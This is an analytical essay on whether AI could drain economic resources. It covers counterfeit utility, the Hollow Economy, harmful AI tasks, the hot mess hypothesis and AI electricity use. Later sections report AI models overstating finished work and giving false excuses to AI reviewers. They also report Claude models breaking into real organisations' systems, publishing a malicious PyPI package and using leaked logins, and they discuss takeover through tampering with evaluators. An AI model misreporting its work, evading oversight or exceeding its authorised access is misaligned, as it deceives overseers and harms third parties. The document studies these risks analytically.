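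Rewards also depend on people making the effort to judge systems. Checking a system takes effort (the subject of the next section), but everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. Harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful. As systems become better at recovering by themselves, they gain less from human support. Lo and Zhao show that the human population can then fall to zero even if some of the systems remain helpful.

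This does not happen in the model if the systems can't recover without people. A shrinking human population can restore fewer systems after each failure, so the number of systems falls and they do less harm. A drain that depends on human support might limit itself in the same way, though possibly only after killing many people. The model assumes that unhelpful systems harm people in proportion to their influence, so it can't show how likely that harm is.

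### Who commands the resources

In the Ely and Szentes model, people own everything and still end up with nothing. Korinek, whose framework treats people and machines alike, considers what happens when machines can own things too. An *absorption frontier* shows every combination of human and machine populations that the economy can sustain. When machines are very productive, both populations can grow up to a point.

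The worked example has a frontier of this kind. If each person needs one unit of consumption goods, 500 machines can support 833 people and 1,000 machines can support 1,000. After that the number falls, to 667 people with 2,000 machines and none with 3,000. The economy without people is also on the frontier, and production alone doesn't determine which point on it the economy reaches.

Korinek argues that the answer depends on who commands the resources. Within the market, machines could gain a larger share because they started with more wealth, were more productive or saved more patiently. Outside the market, they could take resources through superior intelligence or force, as computer viruses already do without being conscious. Taking resources by force contests human control, so it counts as takeover. Patient saving does not, but it requires machines to keep what they earn, an assumption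 that Davidson and Kulveit dispute. Ely and Szentes add a way to reach the same outcome without machines owning or seizing anything, because buyers fail to notice what they are buying.

Korinek's 2018 slides list developments that would be consistent with machines taking a growing share of the economy, including a falling share of income for workers, rising pay for programmers, and rising land prices in Silicon Valley. These are weak evidence, because a technology that people found extremely useful would have the same effects.

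The slides also suggest three policies: guaranteeing a subsistence income, reserving some property for people, and steering technical progress. The income would protect people who had been outbid for food, but it would not help people in the economy of 3,000 machines, where no machine makes anything they could buy. Property reserved for people would help there only if they could still use it to produce something themselves, for instance by farming the land without the machines.

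## Can unchecked AI output crowd out what people consume?

Self-promoting machines spread because buyers can't see what the machines do. The business-school researchers Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu describe an economy in which buyers could check AI work, but checking costs more than they will pay. They keep buying work that looks good but isn't, and producing it uses up resources that would otherwise have gone to people. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) presents the model, which comes from a working paper, as a race between the cost of automation, which is falling fast, and the cost of human checking, which barely moves.

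### Why checking falls behind

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks. A company gives a task to AI when that costs less than a human wage, and more computing power makes this true of more tasks. Whether anyone checks the result depends on a second cost:

cost of checking = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time before a mistake appears, and *S* is the checker's experience. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years. Somebody is responsible for the undetected error during that time, and Catalini, Hui and Wu count this as part of the cost, even though nobody spends the whole time waiting. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee how work will turn out. The company pays for a check only if it costs less than the budget for that task.

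Automation may also make checking more expensive, because AI takes over the routine work that gives people experience. In a made-up example, people spend half their time on routine work and lose a tenth of their experience each year, so their experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. With a wage of 100 and a delay of 10, a check costs 100 × 10 / 5 = 200, which is within the company's budget of 300. If AI then reduces routine work to a fifth of people's time, their experience falls to 2 and the same check costs 100 × 10 / 2 = 500, so the company stops checking.

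In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%, which fits this account. This is weak evidence that checking will suffer, because the shortage of experts would appear only when those workers should have become senior. Companies could also replace the lost practice with simulations, and MIT Sloan suggests that AI could compress years of work experience into months.

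The share of AI work that people check can fall even if they don't lose any skill. Suppose AI does 50 tasks at first, and people can check 40 of them. Later, AI does 100 tasks, many of them harder to judge, and people can check 45. They check more tasks than before, but the share they check has dropped from 80% to 45%.

### The leak

Catalini, Hui and Wu use the term *counterfeit utility* for AI output that passes every measured test but doesn't give people what they wanted. Their examples include software that passes all its tests but contains a hidden security flaw, a tutoring program that keeps students happy by giving them the answers, and an automated hedge fund that earns steady profits until a rare event ruins it. By the time anyone discovers the problem, the electricity and computing power have already been used.

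A company may skip a check that would benefit society. Suppose a check costs $50,000 and would prevent an expected $200,000 of damage, but only a tenth of that damage would fall on the company. The check would save the company only $20,000, so the company skips it. The argument that markets correct waste is weak here because most of the loss falls on someone else. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want stricter liability and compulsory insurance, which would make the company pay for more of the damage. Neither would help much with work that nobody can check at any price.

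They measure the resulting waste, which they call a leak, as

*X* = (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*

*L* is the amount of AI labour, *s* is the verified share, and τ (tau) is alignment, or how closely the AI's work matches what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. With τ = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 and *L* = 100, 50 units of work go unchecked and a tenth of those miss what people wanted, so the leak is 5. If AI labour then rises tenfold to 1,000 and the verified share falls to 0.2, the leak is 0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 80. Most of this sixteenfold increase comes from the larger amount of AI labour, since the leak grows only from 5% to 8% of all AI work.

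Of the other 920 units, people check 200, and these add to the economy's output. The remaining 720 do what people intended, but they have no value in the model because nobody checks them. This understates their value, since most people benefit from phone software they have never checked.

This example also keeps alignment fixed, whereas Catalini, Hui and Wu expect it to fall as AI takes on more work that people can't check. In their model it settles at

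τ = *T* / (*T* + η*g*)

where *T* is the share of human time that goes into supervising AI, *g* is the gap between the tasks AI can do and those people can check, and η (eta) is how quickly alignment decays without supervision. With *T* and η both at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 gives an alignment of 0.91, and a gap of 0.4 gives 0.71. At 0.71, the leak in the larger economy would be about 230 instead of 80. People would have to spend four times as much time on supervision to restore alignment to 0.91.

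It isn't obvious why alignment would decay in this way, since a finished AI model doesn't change just because nobody is watching it. The decay is more plausible if developers train new models on the unchecked output of old ones, or if companies keep choosing whichever system scores best on a flawed test.

### A boom that leaves people with less

Catalini, Hui and Wu then subtract the leak from the resources available to everyone else:

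growth of capital = output − consumption − leak − depreciation

Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment, and depreciation is the part that wears out. Suppose the economy produces 200 units a year and uses 50 to replace worn-out capital. With a leak of 5, people can consume 145 without running down the capital. Some years later, output has risen by 30% to 260 and replacement still takes 50, but the leak has grown to 80, so people can consume only 130. They could keep consuming 145 for a time, but capital would shrink by 15 units a year and output would eventually fall too.

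Catalini, Hui and Wu call this a *Hollow Economy*, in which measured output booms while people get less. A growing leak doesn't automatically cause one. In the example, people would have been better off than before if output had risen above 275.

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect needless financial trades, computer code and lawsuits to inflate measured output. But their formula for output excludes unverified AI work, so such work can't cause a boom in their model. A consistent version would need separate figures for the output that statisticians record and the part that people can use.

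In the model, adding more AI also does more harm than good past a certain point. Suppose alignment is 0.9 and each verified unit of AI labour adds 0.3 units of output. When people verify half the work, an extra unit of AI labour adds 0.15 on average and leaks 0.05. When they verify only a fifth, it adds 0.06 and leaks 0.08, so people would be better off without it. Its owner may still make money from it, since customers pay as much for counterfeit work as for the real thing. Yet raising alignment to 0.93 would make the extra unit worthwhile again. The conclusion therefore depends on small differences in alignment, which nobody knows how to measure that precisely.

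Catalini, Hui and Wu expect a sudden failure rather than a slow depletion. They think hidden faults would build up in software, finance and infrastructure until some unusual event made many systems fail at once. Catalini told Murray that this is technical debt and that "at some point, it'll come due."

The capital equation doesn't predict a shock like this, because it subtracts losses steadily and has no term for hidden faults. In the fuller version of the model, AI labour is proportional to capital, so the leak acts like faster wear. If the economy in the example has 1,000 units of capital, ordinary wear takes 5% a year and the leak takes another 8%, or 80 units. If capital fell to 900 units, there would be less AI labour, and the leak would fall to 72 units a year.

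The forecast of a sudden collapse therefore depends on past examples, which are mixed. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms helped drive buyers out of the US stock market within minutes, but prices soon recovered. In 2021, the pricing model at Zillow's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, overvalued houses. Zillow bore most of the loss and closed the business, as the market argument implies. The Texas power grid failure that year killed people, but AI did not cause it.

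Such a shock would differ from a pure resource drain because switching off the AI systems would not remove the flaws they had left in other software. Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect some unchecked systems to develop aims of their own and resist shutdown, which would be the beginning of a takeover.

### Waste, or a successor's welfare

Whether the leak is a loss at all depends on whose welfare counts. Catalini, Hui and Wu write total welfare at any moment as

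*U*(*C*) + λ*V*(*X*)

The first term is the value people get from their consumption, *C*. The second is the value of what AI systems consume, multiplied by a moral weight λ (lambda). At λ = 0, AI is only a tool and the leak is pure waste. At λ = 1, AI systems are humanity's successors, and resources that go to them are more like an inheritance than a theft.

Giving AI consumption a weight far below 1 can be enough to make the Hollow Economy preferable. Suppose every unit of consumption is worth 1 to whoever receives it, and let λ be the weight on AI consumption. Before the boom in the example, people consume 145 and AI systems 5, so total welfare is 145 + 5λ. In the Hollow Economy it is 130 + 80λ. The two are equal when λ is 0.2, so anyone who gives AI consumption more weight than that should prefer the Hollow Economy. People who accept Duvenaud's picture of more deserving virtual beings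 might well give it that much weight.

Calling the leak useless is therefore partly a moral judgement. But the formula also rests on the empirical assumption that the leak benefits the AI systems. A hidden flaw in a company's software doesn't benefit anyone, human or AI. Someone who cares as much about AI welfare as human welfare could still regard most counterfeit utility as waste.

### Missing units and missing data

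A more basic problem is that the capital equation subtracts the leak, which is an amount of labour, from goods. This makes sense only with a conversion rate, the quantity of goods that one unit of AI labour uses up. If the rate is 1, a leak of 80 uses up 80 units of goods, but if it is a hundredth, the same leak uses up only 0.8, and people can still consume about 209 units in the boom, far more than before. Catalini, Hui and Wu don't give a rate, but they expect AI labour to become extremely cheap, which suggests that the rate would be low and that only an enormous amount of bad work could crowd out much consumption.

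The paper does not estimate alignment, the verified share or any other term in the leak equation from data. Its model can show how a Hollow Economy might arise, but not how likely it is or how soon it could happen.

### Machines that check machines

The verified share could also rise, because AI can check AI. In the model, a company uses whichever check is cheaper, human or machine, and machine checks get cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept that companies will use machine checks but call this a "tempting shortcut", as Murray reports. If the checking system has the same blind spots as the system that did the work, it will approve that system's mistakes.

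Suppose an AI gets 10% of its jobs wrong. A checker that misses 10% of those errors lets errors through in 1% of jobs. If the checker learned from the same data as the AI and misses 80% of the errors, they get through in 8% of jobs, and the company may still believe the figure is 1%. In the model, machine checking therefore makes the verified share look higher while alignment gets worse.

This is a good reason not to let an AI system check its own work, but not a general argument against machine checking. The result depends on how much the checker's errors overlap with the system's, and Catalini, Hui and Wu assume a large overlap without measuring it. A checker that works in a completely different way can avoid the problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used Lean to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release. Lean applies fixed rules of logic, so an argument that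 merely looked convincing to Claude would not pass. Catalini, Hui and Wu also list mathematical proofs among the things that are easy to verify.

However, Lean can only check a proof of a precisely written statement, and nobody can define a good school or a sound business strategy that precisely. The verified share could therefore become very high in mathematics and some kinds of programming while staying low in management, education and politics.

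The claim that people will remain the bottleneck is also partly true by definition. Once a machine can perform a check reliably, that check counts as ordinary automated work in the model. People are left with the checks machines can't do, which could turn out to be a small part of the economy. The strain that AI output already puts on reviewers and software maintainers is better evidence of how large that part is.

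### Products that people buy and wish did not exist

AI products can make people worse off even when buyers know what they are getting, unlike counterfeit utility, which depends on buyers not knowing. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, considers new AI tasks with harmful effects, such as online manipulation and cyberattacks. In a speculative calculation, these tasks appear to raise gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what an economy produces) by 2%, but they lower welfare by the equivalent of a 0.72% loss in consumption.

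The calculation begins with an experiment in which Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students to value social media. TikTok users valued a month's access at $59 but would have paid $28 to get everyone in their social network off the platform. For Instagram users, the figures were $47 and $10. The averages for the two platforms were $53 and $19. Each student stays because the others do, much as each of the 1,000 companies in the earlier example keeps its agent running because its rivals do.

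Acemoglu assumes that the platforms could collect the full $53 as revenue. Each dollar of revenue then comes with about 36 cents of harm (19/53). If the platforms collected only half as much, the harm per dollar would double.

The next step is to estimate how much revenue comes from harmful tasks. Large social media and advertising companies take in about $460 billion a year, or 1.64% of US GDP. Spending on computer security adds at least 0.28%, and Acemoglu assumes that attackers spend at least a third as much as defenders. The total is about 2%, and 2% × 0.36 is 0.72%. (One passage of the paper misprints the result as 0.072%.)

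Acemoglu calls these numbers "merely suggestive", and the 2% probably includes a lot of harmless activity. Two-thirds of the $460 billion is the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and much of that comes from search advertising. The 2% is also what these industries already earn, rather than a forecast of what AI will add. Applying the students' 36 cents to computer security is more speculative still, since the students were valuing TikTok and Instagram.

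Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out that Acemoglu offers no empirical argument that most new AI products would be harmful, and asks whether people use the image generator Midjourney because their friends do, while wishing it didn't exist, or because it is fun. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a LessWrong post, adds that there is no evidence that harm from AI will resemble harm from social media, or that bad new tasks will outweigh good ones.

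These objections rule out the 0.72% as a forecast. They don't refute the reasoning behind it, which is that people can pay for things that leave them all worse off, and that GDP includes those payments. Acemoglu gives energy as another example. If AI models need ever more of it, the extra spending raises GDP without making anyone better off.

The students need a way to leave together. Better checking, the remedy for counterfeit utility, would not help them because they already know what they are buying. The harm is also much smaller than in a Hollow Economy, since a loss of 0.72% would be ordinary waste on a national scale.

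### More productive machines, less production

AI could also reduce what people consume even if everything it produces is useful. In Barkan's *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024), one company is the only seller of goods and the only employer. It has 50 units of capital, which it can combine with human workers or run with AI alone. With AI alone, each unit of capital produces *A* units of output, for a total of 50*A*. The workers own no capital or shares, so wages are their only income.

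In a rough calculation from Barkan's parameters, the company at first produces about 100 units and pays about 45 in wages, which leaves it with 55. Once *A* reaches about 1.2, AI alone can produce 60 units without wages. This leaves the company with more, so it dismisses everyone, and production falls by about 40%. (US production fell by about 30% in the Great Depression.) As AI improves further, production recovers, passing its old level once *A* is above 2. But Barkan warns that the fall could cause a financial crisis, which might stop AI from improving and leave the economy stuck.

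Barkan's model does not describe a resource drain, because the company makes only things people want. Output falls because the company has no competitors, whereas on Imas's island it fell because the people who still had money wanted nothing more. A rival employer could hire the dismissed workers at low wages and sell what they made, so competition would probably protect people in this model, although it ruins them in Ely and Szentes's. Barkan chose the parameters as an illustration, and with some other values production does not fall.

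Barkan suggests requiring the company to support the workers it dismisses, and guesses that it would then wait to automate until doing so no longer reduced production. Using the rough numbers, if the company still had to pay out 45, automating at *A* = 1.2 would leave it with only 15. It would gain from automating only once AI could produce more than 100 units, the amount it made with human workers.

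## Do capable AI systems drift or pursue goals?

The self-promoting machines in Ely and Szentes's model waste resources in every round by making too many copies. Real AI systems fail less predictably. One that fails at random might waste a lot of computing power one day and do its job properly the next, without any lasting aim that would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

### The hot mess hypothesis

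In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that greater intelligence usually makes behaviour less *coherent*, meaning less consistently directed at one goal. He called this the hot mess theory. Humans seem to be the smartest animals, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein was questioning the assumption, behind most stories of AI takeover, that more intelligent machines will also be more coherent.

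Sohl-Dickstein tested the hypothesis by surveying 14 acquaintances, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The machine learning models also seemed far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

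Sohl-Dickstein treats this as a pilot study. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined several questions, including whether something pursues a single fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. Something can have many goals without undermining itself. A thermostat has one goal and Google has a great many, but Google doesn't achieve less as a result. People may also think a crow is less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

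Intelligent machines could still be harmful even if the theory is right. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while a much messier system with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effectiveness of 30.

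### Splitting errors in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

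Suppose an agent should order 100 boxes for a warehouse. If it always orders 110, its squared error is 10² = 100, all from bias. If it orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average squared error is still 100, but the average order is correct, so the error is all variance and incoherence is 1. If it orders 104 and 116 equally often, its average order is 110, so its squared bias is 100, its variance is 36, and its incoherence is 36/136, or about 26%.

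The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions about safety. The researchers based the calculation on the probabilities a model gave to each answer for the multiple-choice questions, and on which tests the repaired code passed for the software. The first three models were at the frontier in the summer of 2025, but newer ones are far more capable, so the results may not hold for current systems.

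### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most consistent finding is that incoherence rises as tasks get longer. Hägele and colleagues sorted tasks by how long a model reasoned or how many actions it took, and errors were less consistent on the longer tasks in every setting. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time. This is only mildly reassuring about shutdown, because an inconsistent system could still resist in, say, one run out of ten.

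Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had much higher incoherence but about the same accuracy. This is a small piece of evidence that the extra computing power they used was mostly wasted.

However, unusually long reasoning may be a result of incoherence rather than its cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

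Model size had a more mixed effect. Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent, while on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

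Averaging several answers reduces incoherence. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If squared bias is 1 and variance is 3, incoherence is 75%, and averaging 30 answers reduces it to about 9%. But this multiplies the computing bill by 30, and it helps little once an agent has deleted a file or spent money.

In a summary for the Alignment Science Blog, the researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that causes a meltdown at the nuclear power plant it is supposed to run because it gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for badly chosen training goals, which could produce consistent errors even in very capable models. That exception covers many of the ways an AI could drain resources. The logistics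 company's forecasting agents, for example, do exactly what their owners asked for, and would still reliably waste electricity if they never made a random mistake.

### What the measure leaves out

Critics object that incoherence measures the share of a system's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would score above 99.9% for incoherence, although it would almost never be wrong. One critic asked why anyone should find such a system reassuring. One of the researchers replied that if the system did pursue a wrong goal, that goal would at least vary between copies and over time.

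The experiments compare the results of separate runs, so they support the point about copies better than the point about time. They don't show whether an agent keeps the same aim within a run. Suppose ten copies of an agent each fixate on a different useless project and defend it for a month. The failures look random as a group, but every copy is pursuing a goal and has a reason to resist shutdown. A researcher on the project accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion, and the revised summary uses the narrower term "error incoherence".

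Critics also challenged the claim about model size, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. They added that the smallest models in the imitation experiment failed consistently because they lacked ability, which reveals little about a capable system with the wrong aim. The reply was that greater intelligence went with more incoherence in two of the three settings. But one of those is the survey, so the imitation experiment is the only clear experimental support. The revised summary calls the relationship inconsistent, which seems fair.

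Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny share of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal, so developers shouldn't expect such behaviour without considerable effort. A critic answered that grammatical English is just as rare among possible behaviours, and AI companies have trained models to produce it. The companies are now working hard on agents that can solve difficult problems over long periods. One of the researchers replied that this work reduces the total number of errors without affecting whether the remaining ones are consistent. That is a reasonable point about the remaining errors, but an agent that succeeds at a task lasting several days must be able to stick to a goal for that long.

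Another critic offered a simpler explanation for why longer attempts at the same question produce more varied answers. A short argument might make only one wrong answer look plausible, while a long one could do this for three. The variation would then come from the question rather than the model. This weakens the claim that long reasoning makes models incoherent, but a company could still use the correlation between length and variation to predict which jobs will go wrong in unexpected ways.

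Another critic accepted the main finding but divided the failures into three types. An agent may read an important instruction early in a long job and later lose track of it. It may never look for information that would have warned it. Or it may understand the situation fully and still make the wrong choice, which is the only type that clearly concerns its values. The critic proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision, then separately prompting the agent to gather more information. Failures that persisted through both tests would be of the third type. The critic expected lost instructions to account for most of the incoherence but had not run the tests.

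### Random answers and large bills

Hägele and colleagues measured whether models reached the right result, which does not by itself predict how much electricity or money a failure will use. If two agents both stop after a minute, one that gives a different wrong answer every time uses no more than one that always gives the same wrong answer. Resource use depends on when agents stop and how much their owners let them spend.

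Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs. In 990 of them the agent finishes after spending $10, and in the other ten it gets stuck and spends its full allowance of $5,000. The total bill is $59,900, and the stuck jobs account for 83% of it. The variance in the agents' answers could still be zero, since all 1,000 might eventually give the same answer. An allowance of $100 per job would reduce the bill to $10,900, whether the stuck agents were drifting or repeatedly checking their work.

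Random mistakes in spending also don't cancel out the way mistakes in ordering boxes can. An agent that orders too few boxes as often as too many gets the average right. But an agent that occasionally spends 500 times too much can't make up for it on another job, because it can't spend less than zero.

However, random failures are less likely than consistent ones to drain enough resources to ruin a country. If a million copies of an agent each have an independent 1% chance of getting stuck, about 10,000 will be stuck at once, and their owners can budget for that. If all the copies share a fault that keeps them spending when electricity prices rise, one price rise could trigger it in all million. Evidence that AI systems drift is therefore a reason to expect ordinary waste, but a much weaker reason to expect a catastrophic drain.

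### Systems that try to look successful

Some failures of recent models clearly have a direction. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that are hard to check. The models often skipped difficult parts, exaggerated what they had done and said they had finished. In a small project that involved reproducing a published study, Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts without saying so.

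When a person asked the model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. With AI reviewers, it was more likely to make excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. The excuses often worked, and reviewers occasionally approved the type of cheating the researcher had told them to look for.

The essay calls this *apparent-success-seeking*. Workers who made only random mistakes would understate their progress about as often as they overstated it, but these models mostly overstated theirs, which is bias in Hägele and colleagues' terms. The researcher does not think the models have a coherent hidden goal. More likely, they have a collection of habits that training rewarded because the graders couldn't easily tell good work from work that looked good. The behaviour is therefore evidence against pure drift, but only weak evidence of long-term goal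 pursuit.

The evidence also suggests that these systems don't consume resources endlessly. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and tended to stop after using about 50% to 70% of it. An agent that stops early saves computing power, but the waste falls on people who rely on its unfinished work, much as it does with counterfeit utility. This fits the earlier argument that selection favours lazy systems over ambitious ones.

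A researcher at Redwood Research still sees a route to takeover. If training rewards the appearance of success over increasingly long periods, a system could learn to tamper with whatever people will later use to judge it, and eventually to take control of the judging. The researcher gives a 70% chance that the specific problems will be much smaller within a year and a 45% chance that they will be almost gone, but expects similar behaviour to persist where even experts disagree about what good work is. These are one person's impressions, drawn partly from other users, and the researcher's tasks were unusually hard to check, so routine programming under close supervision should produce far fewer such failures.

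### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Security tests provide more detailed evidence of persistence. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth. In each test, Anthropic asked Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

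In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It had read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a software package that did not yet exist, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It took hundreds of actions trying to obtain an email account and a phone number, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It published the package after about 1,400 actions, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked login details, which Claude used to enter the live database of the company that owned it. The run timed out while Claude was preparing another malicious package.

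Much of this was a long, fruitless loop that ended only because of a time limit. But an agent drifting at random would hardly have kept to one plan for so long, so the case supports goal pursuit, though the goal was the one its testers had set. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had aims beyond the task, hid their actions or worked with other agents. The computing power used in a single run was also trivial compared with the potential harm from the break-ins. The case shows that a system can persist for more than a thousand actions and do damage without seeking power for itself.

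Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. According to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it made a similar argument in a letter to the US Congress and later walked it back. For the September assessment, Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1%. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

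Anthropic ran another experiment that resembles the critic's test for lost instructions. It replayed parts of the run and inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it took three turns in between. Without a reminder it never stopped. The original instructions had set no such limit, so the model had not forgotten one. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. An agent like this might ignore yesterday's instruction to save electricity but still obey a new order to stop. It could drain resources without resisting control, provided somebody kept watching it.

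The other incidents are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It knew that the company was real but assumed that the test covered it. It went ahead much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests that it was pursuing a goal but that people could redirect it. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but it continued in most replays, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

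In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment, but the incident seems to support neither side. An agent with no way to quit will keep using resources whether it is drifting or pursuing a goal, and its owners can fix that by giving it a way to stop.

The UK AI Security Institute saw similar variation when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. This wide variation between runs doesn't mean that the nine runs lacked direction.

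Anthropic's simulations show how the incoherence measure could mislead here. In a recreation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Suppose a harmful run scores 1 and a harmless run scores 0, and the correct score is always 0. Mythos 5 then has a squared bias of 0.64 and a variance of 0.16, so its incoherence is 20%. The newer models have a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so their incoherence is 70%. They score as much more incoherent because they misbehave less often, yet each harmful run could be just as goal-directed as before.

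### Why the risk is low for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It argues, among other things, that severe misalignment across many situations would very likely have been noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but removed nothing.

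This conclusion gives little support to the hot mess theory, because a system with a stable harmful goal but too little skill to achieve it would also pose a low risk. Jurkovic and colleagues mostly attribute models' safety to their lack of skill, a protection that will weaken as models improve. If models are instead safe because their failures are random, greater capability might bring more serious accidents without bringing a takeover closer.

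## How much AI absorbs, and what it gives back

AI systems can't waste more electricity than they use, whether they drift or pursue goals. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, estimates that data centres, the buildings full of computers on which most AI runs, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. One TWh would supply roughly 90,000 American homes for a year.

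### Electricity and household bills

| | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| Share of world electricity | 1.5% | about 3% |
| AI-focused data centres | about 155 TWh | about 465 TWh |
| Share of world electricity | about 0.5% | about 1.5% |

The figures for AI-focused data centres are rougher than the IEA's own figures for all data centres. The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused centres rose by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030. *IEA*, a short market brief by Tech Jack Solutions, puts the 2030 amount at about 465 TWh, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites a similar estimate from the research firm Gartner, which forecasts that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 31%, or about 175 TWh.

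Kolasi and Damiani (2026), in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, estimate that AI accounts for about 1.1% of world energy demand in 2026 and argue that its climate footprint is more than five times as large as others had reported. Total energy use, which includes petrol and heating gas, is much larger than electricity use, so their estimate is further from the IEA's than it appears from the percentages.

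Despite booming investment, the IEA kept its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 close to its forecast from a year earlier, because data centres can't grow faster than the supply of equipment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the bottlenecks. Electricity use could rise faster after 2030 if manufacturers clear them.

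Demand is also much more concentrated than the world totals suggest. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Bahi cites a forecast of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, mentions a homeowner who blames AI for her rising energy bill. Whether she is right depends on her local grid. According to the IEA, new demand can raise prices where supply is tight and lower them where power stations and lines have spare capacity.

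Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours, the charge can fall to 8.3 cents. But if serving the data centre adds $500 million a year in costs for lines and power stations, the charge rises to 12.5 cents. If the data centre then uses only half the electricity it asked for, everyone pays 13.6 cents. None of these charges depends on whether the data centre's work is useful. The IEA warns of this kind of mismatch between requested and actual use, since data centres fill up gradually and often request larger connections than they need at first. Regulators can protect households by charging data centres for the upgrades.

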